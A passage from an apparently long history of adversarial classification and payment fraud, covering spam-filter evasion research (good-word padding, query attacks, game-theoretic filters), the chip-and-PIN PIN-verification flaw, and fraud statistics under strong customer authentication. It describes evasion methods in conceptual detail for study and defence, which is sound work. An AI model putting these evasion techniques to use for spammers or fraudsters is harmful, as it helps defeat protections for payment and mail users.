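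He exaggerated somewhat, because eBay's own payment service, Billpoint, was still competing with PayPal after that. But the remark fits Fawcett and Provost's prediction about easier prey. It also suggests that PayPal could survive without a perfect defence, as long as it improved faster than other companies facing the same thieves.

Levchin is not sure that PayPal should have been stricter from the start. He says in the podcast that it could have asked every new customer to fax a driving licence, but then it might never have grown so quickly. Customers would have found the request a nuisance, and PayPal was still competing for them in 2000.

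## 2002 to 2016: spam filters and the mathematics of an adapting opponent

Companies that fought fraud in the 1990s rarely published what they learned about their opponents. The first mathematical theories of an adapting opponent came mostly from people who worked on spam. A spam filter screens messages much as a fraud detection system screens payments, and blocking a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through.

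Spam was easier to study than fraud. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues chose it for *Adversarial Classification* (2004) partly because spammers changed their methods quickly and partly because data was widely available, unlike in most fields with an opponent. Feedback was also fast, because a spammer could open an account with an email provider, send messages to it and see which ones arrived. Spammers' tricks were visible to anyone with an inbox, whereas a payment made using a card thief's new method looks like any other until somebody disputes it. In a talk at MIT reported in Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, listed spellings such as "V1agra", which a person reads easily but simple word-blocking software misses.

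### A filter that counts words

Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing rules to recognise spam. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described the statistical filter he wrote instead.

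He began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 honest ones, and counted how often each word appeared in each collection. If a word appears *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* honest ones, its spam probability is

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*).

A word that appears 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail gets a spam probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.8. The 2 in the formula doubles the count from legitimate mail to reduce false positives. Graham also kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could decide whether a message was spam.

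When a message arrives, the filter picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P*(spam) = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / [*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅)].

Graham's filter treats a message as spam if its calculated spam probability is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99. A message with both words and no other evidence would have a 99.97% probability of being spam.

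This kind of filter is called naive Bayes. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and is "naive" because it assumes that each word is independent evidence. Graham told USENIX in an interview that he had not invented the idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. He reported that it missed fewer than five spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. Those figures came from his own inbox, at a time when spammers had little reason to write messages to get past his filter.

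Innocent words count in a message's favour as much as suspicious words count against it. Suppose the spammer adds two words with spam probabilities of 0.01 to the message above. The message's spam probability falls from 99.97% to about 25%, and it passes, although it still contains all its suspicious words. Graham found one spam that had got through this way by accident, because it contained "perl", "python" and the surname of one of his friends.

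Graham was optimistic that his filter would hold up even if spammers knew exactly how it worked. Each user's filter would learn from that user's own mail, so a spammer would not know which words it treated as innocent. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password to Graham's inbox but would not help a spammer reach most other people. He also expected the filter to keep up with altered spellings, because a misspelt word that never appears in legitimate mail is even stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

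### How well padding worked

Spammers did start to pad their messages with innocent words. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer needed to add. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Each user had labelled only a few messages, so each filter was shared by all users and lacked the personal word lists on which Graham had relied.

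One of the two was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up a weight for each word and compares the total with a threshold, but its training sets the weights to separate spam from honest mail as well as possible. With both filters set to flag 10% of legitimate messages, it missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes. (The 10% is partly an artefact, because users sometimes mislabelled their mail.)

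Some of the simulated spammers could only guess which words would help. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because real spammers had already used random words so much. Adding common English words helped, but a typical blocked message needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them to get through. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. Other simulated spammers could send test messages to the filter and see which it blocked. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

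| Spammer's information | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public word lists | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests, stopping at the first useful words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests, searching for the most useful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail was much easier to beat once the spammer could test it, so choosing on past accuracy alone would have meant choosing the weaker defence. The more accurate filter had given a few words very large weights, so a few words were enough to disguise a message. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes.

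Whether the tests are worth running depends on how much spam they help to deliver. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get ten million spams past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

They considered several defences. Looking for lists of unrelated words would fail, because a spammer can put the words into plausible sentences. Giving random wrong answers would misclassify real mail, and a spammer could still test more often and average the results. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. Padding had cut the spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the word list, and had left the maximum entropy filter blocking almost none. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack, or slightly more.

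In this experiment, however, the spammers kept using the old word lists. A real spammer would test the retrained filter and find new words, so the outcome would depend on who was faster. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, "and hope!", that it would be the defender. Retraining can also make a filter mark legitimate mail as spam, because ordinary words that appear in thousands of spams start to count as evidence of spam. This is a form of poisoning, even if the spammer only meant to evade the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment of this kind, in which misleading training messages raised a filter's false positives.

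### A game in which each side has costs

Dalvi and colleagues wanted the defender to anticipate the spammer's response instead of waiting for it. They described the contest as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and may also have to pay to measure a feature, as when an investigator checks somebody's background. Adversary gains when a malicious item passes and loses something for each change it makes to that item. It can't alter honest items.

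Let *x* be the original spam, *x*′ an altered version and *W*(*x*, *x*′) the total cost of the changes. If the filter would block *x*, the spammer looks for the cheapest *x*′ that it would pass. The spammer then makes the change only if

*W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*,

where Δ*U* is the gain from getting the message through. This is the break-even rule from section 1 with success certain, because the spammer in this game knows the filter exactly. The cost includes damage to the message itself, since a spammer gains nothing from a disguise so thorough that the email no longer sells the product.

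Classifier can now work backwards. When a message *x*′ arrives, the filter no longer relies on how often spammers write such a message in the first place. It adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that a sensible spammer would have turned into *x*′:

*P*(*x*′ given spam, after changes) = sum of *P*(*x* given spam) over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′.

The probability of *x*′ among honest messages stays the same. Suppose that spam and honest mail are equal in volume, and that a certain wording appears in one honest message in 1,000 but occurs naturally in only one spam message in 10,000. A message with that wording is then ten times as likely to be honest as spam. But if the wording is also the easiest disguise for 5% of all spam, and spammers use it, the message is about 50 times as likely to be spam as honest. A filter can also clear some honest messages this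 way. If a message looks a little like spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the lack of a disguise suggests that no spammer sent it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on the mail of a linguistics discussion list, which contained 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through. In one version of the test, the spammer lost 1 point for each word added, and in another, 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym. In a third, the spammer lost points for each character added. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spams when the spammer changed nothing.

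| Spammer's method | Spams missed by ordinary filter | Spams missed by filter that anticipates changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words completely defeated the ordinary filter but did not help the spammer against the other filter. Synonym substitutions were harder to undo. False positives did not rise in any of the three cases.

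These results depend on strong assumptions. The filter was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs, gains and method, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues agreed that the players would not know each other's figures exactly, but thought each could make a rough guess.

They also let the game continue for many rounds, with the spammer studying the latest filter each time. The filter that anticipated changes did better than the ordinary one in every round, but in the version where the spammer added words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Innocent words that the spammer added in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became innocent again and the spammer used them again, so the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues expected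 such systems always to need regular human intervention, and suggested letting people add new features between rounds.

### How many questions an attacker has to ask

In a second paper, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can submit any item and learn only whether the filter flags it. The attacker starts with one flagged item and one that passes, and has an ideal item, such as the email with the best sales pitch. Each departure from the ideal has a cost:

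*a*(*x*) = *a*₁|*x*₁ − *x*₁*| + … + *a*ₙ|*x*ₙ − *x*ₙ*|,

where *x** is the ideal item, *n* is the number of features and *a*ᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. The aim is to find the cheapest item that passes, or one nearly as cheap. An attacker doesn't need a complete surrogate model (a copy or approximation of the defender's model) to do this.

They studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as DC-1 did. Naive Bayes filters belong to this class. An attacker who has found one item on each side of the threshold can change one feature at a time and see how far it has to move before the verdict changes, which reveals its weight relative to the others. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow a value to about a thousandth of the original range.

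If features can take any numerical value, the disguise with the lowest cost changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. Suppose one feature lowers the score by 6 for each unit and costs 2, while another lowers it by 4 and costs 1. The first lowers the score by 3 per unit of cost and the second by 4, so the attacker should change only the second. Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum cost with a polynomial number of questions, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every combination would take exponentially many.

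Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, make the filter harder to learn. Even finding out whether a feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But an attacker can evade the filter without fully learning it. If all changes count equally, the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with a polynomial number of questions.

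A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Against the Hotmail filters, an attacker choosing from 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. With lists of only 1,000 words, the medians ranged from 9,000 to 25,000. The median disguise required less than 17% more alteration than the minimum. But in 16% of the attempts on naive Bayes and 28% of those on maximum entropy, the attacker never found the pair of messages needed to begin.

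A question costs a spammer almost nothing, but a card thief who lost a $10 card with each one would spend $90,000 on 9,000 questions. The bypass in section 1 raised the average profit per attempt by $100. At that rate, the thief would recover the $90,000 after 900 attempts, unless the defender repaired the system first. The cost would be lower if each card survived several tests or if the model had few features.

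The theorems also assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can change them freely. A card thief often can't do either, because the thief has no access to features such as the cardholder's history. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the classifier gives inconsistent answers, when querying it takes too many resources, or when the defender retrains it while the attacker is still testing it. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers and a few simple logical rules, so little in them applies to the neural networks that banks and processors now use.

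### Letting the defender move first

A defender usually has to install a model before anyone attacks it. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made this order part of the game. In a Stackelberg game, named after an economist, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. Here the leader chooses the weights *w* of a filter, and the follower, who represents all senders of email, changes future messages to suit their own interests. The leader chooses

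*w** = the *w* that minimises the leader's cost after the follower's best reply to *w*.

If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader prepares for the most harmful one.

Earlier models often assumed that the opponent wanted to hurt the defender as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit, which does not exactly match the defender's loss. Other models had both players move at the same time and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Such models can fail if the opponent tests the filter first, as spammers do.

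Optimisation problems that contain another optimisation problem are generally hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer found conditions under which the follower's best reply is simply to shift each message's features along the direction of the filter's weights. They could then substitute this reply into the leader's problem and use standard software to look for a solution, although it might be only locally optimal.

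They trained filters on 400 messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections, one of which covered about three years. Their best version did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and worse in six. Against the simultaneous-move model, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. On a collection gathered within a few months, the game models had little advantage, probably because the spam had hardly changed. Their advantage also shrank with more training data, and they took much longer to train.

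The later messages came from real spammers, but like the criminals in the tests of Nestor's network and DC-1, they had not faced the model being tested. The test therefore shows only that planning for an opponent can help a filter stay accurate on later messages. Section 8 describes a game-theoretic fraud detector that researchers tested on real payments in 2026.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) asks how well the first player can possibly do. It begins with a school that chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, having noticed that children from homes with many books do well. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books. The number then stops being informative, because the extra books have not changed the children.

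Their players are Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, who stands for everyone the rule judges, sees it and can change features *x* into *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The best reply, Δ(*x*), is the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

A rejected person gains 2 by moving from −1 to +1, so they change their features only if some accepted *y* costs less than 2 to reach. If *h*(*x*) is the correct answer for the person's original features, Jury's score is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*). The strategic maximum is the highest score any rule can achieve. It may be below 100% even if Jury knows the correct answer for everyone, because some people who should be rejected can make themselves look like people who should be accepted at a cost below 2.

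Here, unlike in the game by Dalvi and colleagues, honest people can change their features too. A good rule may therefore be stricter than it would be if nobody gamed it, because deserving people can make a small extra effort to meet it.

The main positive result concerns separable costs, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

The cost of a change is then the price of the new position minus the value of the old one, or zero if that difference is negative. Buying books fits this form, because going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that learns from labelled examples and gets as close as desired to the strategic maximum. For costs in general, even getting close to the maximum is NP-hard.

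They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. The costs reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review, for instance by removing the link it was written to spread.

Hardt and colleagues hoped that such rules could replace secrecy in some cases. Details of a secret rule can leak, and outsiders can often work them out from its decisions, as the experiments with test messages had shown. But Hardt and colleagues accepted that secrecy might prove necessary for some problems.

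### Why retraining may not settle

Many defenders retrain their models whenever their opponents change. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied when this process converges. A number ρ measures how much the data shift when the model changes, relative to the shape of the model's error function. Earlier work had proved that repeated retraining converges if ρ is below 1.

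An example with a single setting shows why. Let *x* be the model's setting, and suppose opponents respond so that the best setting next time is −ρ*x*. With ρ = 0.5, retraining moves the setting from 1 to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and it soon settles near zero. With ρ = 1, the setting switches between 1 and −1 indefinitely, much like the spam filter whose performance alternated between two levels.

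The resting point in this small case is obviously zero. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that with many features, when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a resting point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. So clumsy retraining is not the only source of the difficulty.

They also strengthened the negative result on strategic classification. When the best rule is too hard to find, a common fallback is to improve a rule one decision at a time until no single change helps, but they proved that reaching such a point can also be hard. Both proofs concern the worst cases, so a particular shop or bank may have an easier problem, and the efficient algorithm for separable costs still works. A resting point, where retraining no longer changes the model, is also not necessarily good for the defender.

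### A shop that trusts old accounts

Suppose a shop accepts orders from accounts older than 30 days without further checks, because nearly all its past frauds came from new ones. Keeping an account costs a fraudster 2 a day, and a successful fraud earns 100. Waiting 30 days costs 60, which leaves a profit of 40. Once fraudsters know the rule, they wait, and the shop's figures on new accounts no longer help it catch them.

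In Hardt and colleagues' terms, the cost of turning an account of age *x* into one of age *y* is max{0, 2*y* − 2*x*}, which is separable. The fraudster waits only if this cost is less than 100, which for a new account means up to 50 days. A threshold above 50 days therefore deters the fraudster, but it also turns away honest customers whose accounts are between 30 and 50 days old. If there are 200 of them a month and each would have brought in a profit of 10, the shop loses 2,000 a month. If a fraud costs the shop 100, the stricter rule saves money only if it prevents more than 20 frauds a month.

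In general, the threshold has to exceed *x* + *G*/*d*, where *x* is the account's age when the fraudster gets it, *G* is the gain and *d* is the daily cost. Small changes in these figures matter a lot.

| Situation | Threshold must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 50 days |
| Waiting costs 1 a day | 100 days |
| Each account serves for two frauds | 100 days |
| Fraudster starts with an account 20 days old | 70 days |

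The shop knows none of these figures for certain. A fraudster who uses a program to manage hundreds of accounts may pay much less than 2 a day for each.

### Moves that the model leaves out

A wrong estimate of a known cost may do limited damage, as the tests on review spam suggest, but leaving out a move is more serious. In the shop's model, the only way to have an old account is to wait. A threshold of 51 days does not stop a fraudster who can take over a real customer's two-year-old account or buy a 60-day-old account for 30. The buyer makes a profit of 70, more than the fraudster made by waiting under the original rule. Omitting a move has the same effect as giving it an infinite cost, so allowing for errors of 10% or 20% in the cost estimates does not correct the omission.

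Spammers made such moves all the time. In one version of the game by Dalvi and colleagues, spammers could only add words, and in another they could only replace words with synonyms. Graham-Cumming described spammers who also misspelt words and used HTML formatting to evade filters. Someone has to notice a new trick and add it to the model before the mathematics can account for it. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing a threshold for a known trick than for predicting the next one.

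But a defender can sometimes make attacks less profitable without listing the attacker's possible moves. Graham had argued in 2002 that filters would force spammers to tone down their sales pitches, whichever trick they used to get through, so fewer people would reply and fewer businesses would find spam worth sending. The weakness in this argument, which he half acknowledged, was that sending spam cost almost nothing. Spammers therefore made money from at most 15 replies per million messages, and replies could fall a long way before they gave up.

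The shop can do something similar by reducing the gain. Suppose it sends at most 25 worth of goods to any address until an order sent there has been paid for without dispute. A fraudster who waits 30 days now spends 60 to earn at most 25, and one who buys an old account spends 30. Both lose money, so the shop does not have to guess which of them it will face. The limit also restricts some honest customers, such as those who have just moved house or want to send an expensive present. It fails against anyone who can get an account for less than 25 or collect the goods from the real customer's doorstep.

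## 2004 to 2026: chip cards and the move of fraud to other channels

The magnetic stripe on a payment card had the same weakness as an analogue mobile phone. The stripe gave the shop's terminal identical data at every purchase, so anyone who copied the data could write them to a blank card. The bank could check that the data were correct, but not that they came from the card it had issued. The only evidence about the person holding the card was a signature, which shop staff judged by eye.

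### What a chip card proves

A payment card's chip is a small computer that holds a secret key and never reveals it. Most chip cards follow a standard called EMV, named after its developers, Europay, Mastercard and Visa. *Chip and PIN is broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) divides a payment into three steps.

1. The terminal authenticates the card by checking a digital signature that only the issuing bank could have made.
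2. The terminal verifies the cardholder. The customer types a PIN, the terminal usually passes it to the chip, and the chip replies that it is right or wrong.
3. The bank authorises the transaction. The chip uses its secret key to turn the amount, the date and a number that changes every time into a code. The bank knows the key, repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if it gets the same code.

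A criminal who records a chip payment obtains a code that works only for that payment. The chip proves that the card is genuine, and the PIN is evidence that the right person was holding it. Neither helps when a customer types a card number into a website. Banks also kept the magnetic stripe on their cards so that customers could use them in countries without chip terminals.

### Britain after 2004

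Britain introduced chip and PIN between 2003 and 2005 and made it mandatory in 2006 (Murdoch, *Chip & PIN 5 years on*, 2010). In *Chip and Spin* (2005), Anderson, Bond and Murdoch pointed out that fraud had risen during the introduction and warned that customers stood to lose most from the change. A bank that trusts its PIN check can argue that a customer who disputes a payment must have been careless or dishonest.

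The table gives losses on British cards in millions of pounds. The figures for 2004 and 2008 come from APACS, the banks' payments association at the time. Later figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the industry's current trade body, which compiles it from its members' data. The totals include some smaller types of fraud.

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
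| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 37 | 5 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 115 | 54 | 96 | 110 |
| Remote purchases | 151 | 328 | 432 | 424 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 618 | 595 |

Counterfeit fraud was higher in 2008 than before chip cards were introduced, because criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies abroad. It has fallen almost continuously since, which UK Finance attributes to the chip in Britain and its later spread to other countries.

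The timing supports this. British shops had already used chip terminals for a decade by 2016, so those terminals cannot explain why counterfeit fraud fell from £36.9 million to £4.7 million over the next five years. During that time, the United States, where counterfeit cards were often used, was installing chip terminals. The pandemic also stopped people travelling, but the losses did not rise again when travel resumed.

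The PIN had a more temporary effect on lost and stolen cards. Losses halved by 2008 and have since returned almost to their old level, before adjusting for inflation. Thieves watch or film people entering their PINs before stealing their cards. They can also make contactless payments, which usually need no PIN and accounted for £46.8 million of fraud in 2025.

### The United States after October 2015

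American banks and shops moved to chips a decade later. In October 2015 the card networks changed their rules on who paid for counterfeit fraud. If a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop that could read only stripes, the shop or its bank now bore the loss instead of the bank that had issued the card.

Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud* reports that counterfeiting made up 44% of American card fraud in 2015. In *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, Cordray (2016) expected criminals to turn to remote payments, as they had in other countries. In *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) used a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks to measure how fraud had changed.

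| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud rate, basis points | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Remote fraud rate, basis points | 15.4 | 18.7 |
| Overall fraud rate, basis points | 13.6 | 13.5 |

The remote rate for 2015 can be calculated from the other figures. In-person fraud fell by a fifth and remote fraud rose by a third, but the overall rate hardly changed.

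### How much of this was displacement?

Remote fraud would have grown in any case, because people were buying more online. The survey's totals and rates imply that remote card payments rose from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion, or 11%. If remote fraud had grown at the same pace, it would have reached $3.77 billion in 2016. The actual figure was $0.80 billion higher, almost the same amount as the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud. The growth of remote buying therefore explains roughly a third of the increase in remote fraud.

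This looks like displacement, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Fraud was already rising before the liability rule changed. In a separate survey of banks, which included cash withdrawals, the card fraud rate rose from 7.99 basis points in 2012 to 10.80 in 2015. Data breaches also supplied thieves with card numbers, which they could use online regardless of security in shops. Only 26.4% of in-person spending used the chip in 2016, so the move to chip payments was still at an early stage.

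The Federal Reserve (2018) also reported that counterfeit fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, only about half as much as in-person fraud did, while every other type of fraud rose. Some criminals must therefore have used lost cards or stolen identities online instead of in shops, unless the banks classified the cases inconsistently.

Differences between shops give better evidence about the chip itself. PYMNTS's *Visa Says Chip Cards Reduced Counterfeit Fraud By 66 Percent* cites an earlier claim by Visa that counterfeit fraud fell by 52% in the first full year, but by only 14% across all merchants. The 52% figure apparently describes merchants that had installed chip terminals. Some counterfeiters may have moved to shops that still read the stripe. The 14% figure is close to the Federal Reserve's, so it is more believable than a company's claim would be on its own.

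These figures are convincing evidence that chips reduce counterfeiting. But they do not track individual criminals, and no country introduced chips in randomly chosen towns, so the figures are not enough to determine how many counterfeiters took up online fraud, how many stopped, or how much of the online fraud came from newcomers.

### A missing check

In February 2010, Steven Murdoch, Saar Drimer, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond of Cambridge University demonstrated a flaw in chip and PIN itself that let a thief pay with a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. They reported that more than 730 million EMV cards were then in circulation.

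The fault lay in the second step of the payment, where the terminal could not verify that the reply about the PIN came from the chip. IT Pro's *Researchers claim chip and PIN is 'broken'* explained that criminals could make the terminal register a correct PIN while the card reported to the bank that no PIN had been used. The card and its code were genuine, so the bank approved the payment. The bank's records could then suggest that the victim had given away the PIN.

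Banks could have caught the contradiction by comparing the terminal's record of the PIN check with the card's, but many did not. Schneier (2010), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*, quotes Anderson's explanation that several organisations had written specifications for different parts of the system, but none took responsibility for listing the checks that a bank's own computers should make. According to Anderson, hundreds of banks therefore made the same mistake separately, each believing that the specifications covered everything.

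The UK Cards Association, the card industry's trade body, denied that chip and PIN was broken. It argued that the method was too complicated to threaten customers, since criminals had easier ways to use a stolen card. Later that year it asked Cambridge to remove a student's thesis on the flaw from the web, but the university refused.

Criminals were using the method by 2011. That May, the French banks' card group noticed that a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier were being used in Belgium (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015, *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*). Ferradi and colleagues examined the evidence and described the fraud as probably the most sophisticated yet seen on smart cards. About 40 altered cards had appeared, and the net loss was less than €600,000, or at most about €15,000 a card.

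Criminals did use the method, contrary to the trade body's prediction, but the trade body was right that they had easier ways to steal. In 2008, card fraud in Britain alone cost about a thousand times as much as these forgeries. Each forgery required a stolen card and skilled work, and became useless once the bank blocked the card, so the method was much harder to expand than the automated account opening that nearly ruined PayPal.

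Banks could fix this by making the missing comparison and refusing payments where the two accounts disagreed. The chip's secret key and the PIN stayed the same. But each bank had to make the fix itself, so a thief could still profit from the cards of any bank that had not.

### Proving who is buying online

The card networks introduced 3-D Secure in the early 2000s to combat remote fraud. It connects an online shop's checkout to the bank that issued the card, so the bank can check the buyer's identity before approving the payment. In early versions, the buyer usually had to enter a password. Newer versions send the bank details about the purchase and the buyer's device, and the bank decides whether to ask for further proof.

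European law made this proof compulsory for many payments. Strong customer authentication requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a criminal who intercepts a code for a €20 purchase can't use it to spend €2,000 elsewhere.

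The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) compares card payments made with and without this authentication in 2024. Payments without it had twice the fraud rate by value within the European Economic Area, and three times the rate when the recipient's payment company was outside the area, where the rule may not apply. Fraud was also about 17 times as common on payments to recipients outside the area as on domestic payments.

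These card comparisons probably reflect a real benefit, but they don't measure it exactly, because the payments also differ in other ways. Among bank transfers, for example, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks applying the check to larger and riskier payments.

The exemptions help show where criminals go. Companies may skip authentication for small payments, payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted, and payments their own software rates as low risk. A company that does so is liable if the payment was unauthorised. The table gives fraud rates by value for cards issued in the area, with a range where the two halves of 2024 differed.

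| Card payments in 2024 | Basis points |
|---|---|
| All card payments | 3.3 |
| In person | 0.7 |
| Remote | 9.1 |
| Remote and exempt, trusted recipient | 2–3 |
| Remote and exempt, judged low risk | 8–9 |
| Remote and exempt, small payment | 10–11 |
| Remote and unauthenticated, started by the shop under an earlier agreement | 12–15 |

Payments that the companies' software judged low risk had a fraud rate, by value, almost as high as that of remote card payments in general. The software may still have been useful, since the payments it rejected might have had a much higher rate. But when a low score lets a payment skip authentication, criminals have a reason to produce payments with low scores. The EBA and ECB suspect that criminals are targeting commonly used exemptions.

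UK Finance reports that criminals also trick people into revealing the one-time codes that banks send them, then use the codes to buy something or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet on another phone. Registering the card is more valuable to the thief because it can lead to several payments. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* lists such wallet fraud among the main techniques that European payment companies now face.

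Britain, which kept the European rule after leaving the EU, enforced it for online card payments from March 2022. Losses from remote purchases fell from £412.5 million in 2021 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. The number of cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025, much faster than losses. This fits the adaptation cycle in section 1, although more online purchases would also produce more cases.

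But criminals now earn less from each bypass. The average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals had to commit fraud on 2.2 times as many cards to steal slightly less money in total. UK Finance believes that authentication helped to reduce the average. In section 1's break-even rule, authentication lowered the gain *G* even where it failed to prevent the fraud.

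### Card fraud as a share of spending

Total losses to card fraud can rise even when the share of spending lost to fraud falls, if people spend more on their cards. In UK Finance's figures, which cover ten years, fraud losses on British cards fell by about a third as a share of spending.

| Year | Losses, £ million | Basis points of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 618 | 8.4 |
| 2017 | 565 | 8.3 |
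| 2018 | 671 | 7.0 |
| 2019 | 621 | 8.4 |
| 2020 | 574 | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 525 | 6.3 |
| 2022 | 556 | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 551 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 593 | 6.0 |
| 2025 | 595 | 5.7 |

The figure for 2018 is probably wrong. With losses of £671 million, a rate of 7.0 would mean card spending jumped by two-fifths in 2018 and fell back in 2019. The downward trend doesn't depend on that figure, because the rate also fell by a quarter between 2020 and 2025.

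Between 2021 and 2025 the sum stolen rose by 13% while the fraud rate fell by a tenth. The sum rose because spending grew faster than the rate fell. At the 2016 rate, spending in 2025 would have produced losses of about £877 million, some £280 million more than the actual figure. Losses also rose while the rate fell in the European Economic Area between 2023 and 2024, when the value of card fraud grew by 4% and its rate fell slightly. But the European series is too short to establish a trend, and the rate was even lower in early 2022.

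British banks also report that they stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud by value, 69% in 2025 compared with 61% in 2016. The amount they prevented rose from £986 million to £1,333 million over the same period. The prevented amounts are the banks' own estimates of what criminals would have taken.

This is strong evidence against the idea that adaptive criminals always beat automated defences in the end. For a decade, criminals had a bulk supply of stolen card numbers, a growing online market and people they could trick into revealing codes, yet they took a shrinking share of card spending. Chips, authentication and fraud detection systems all changed during the period, so we cannot tell from the series which of them caused the decline. The series also omits the cost of the defences and the legitimate payments that banks refused by mistake. Because it covers only cards, it leaves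 out scams in which customers send bank transfers, which section 7 discusses.

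## 2007 to 2026: people who profited by predicting trading algorithms

Trading software spends its owner's money, whereas a fraud detection system decides whether other people's payments go through. Anyone who can predict the software's next price can try to buy from it for too little or sell to it for too much. Brokers let software trade long before anyone let language models run shops or hold funds, so some of the earliest well-documented cases of people exploiting an automated economic agent come from stock exchanges.

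### Two day traders and a market maker

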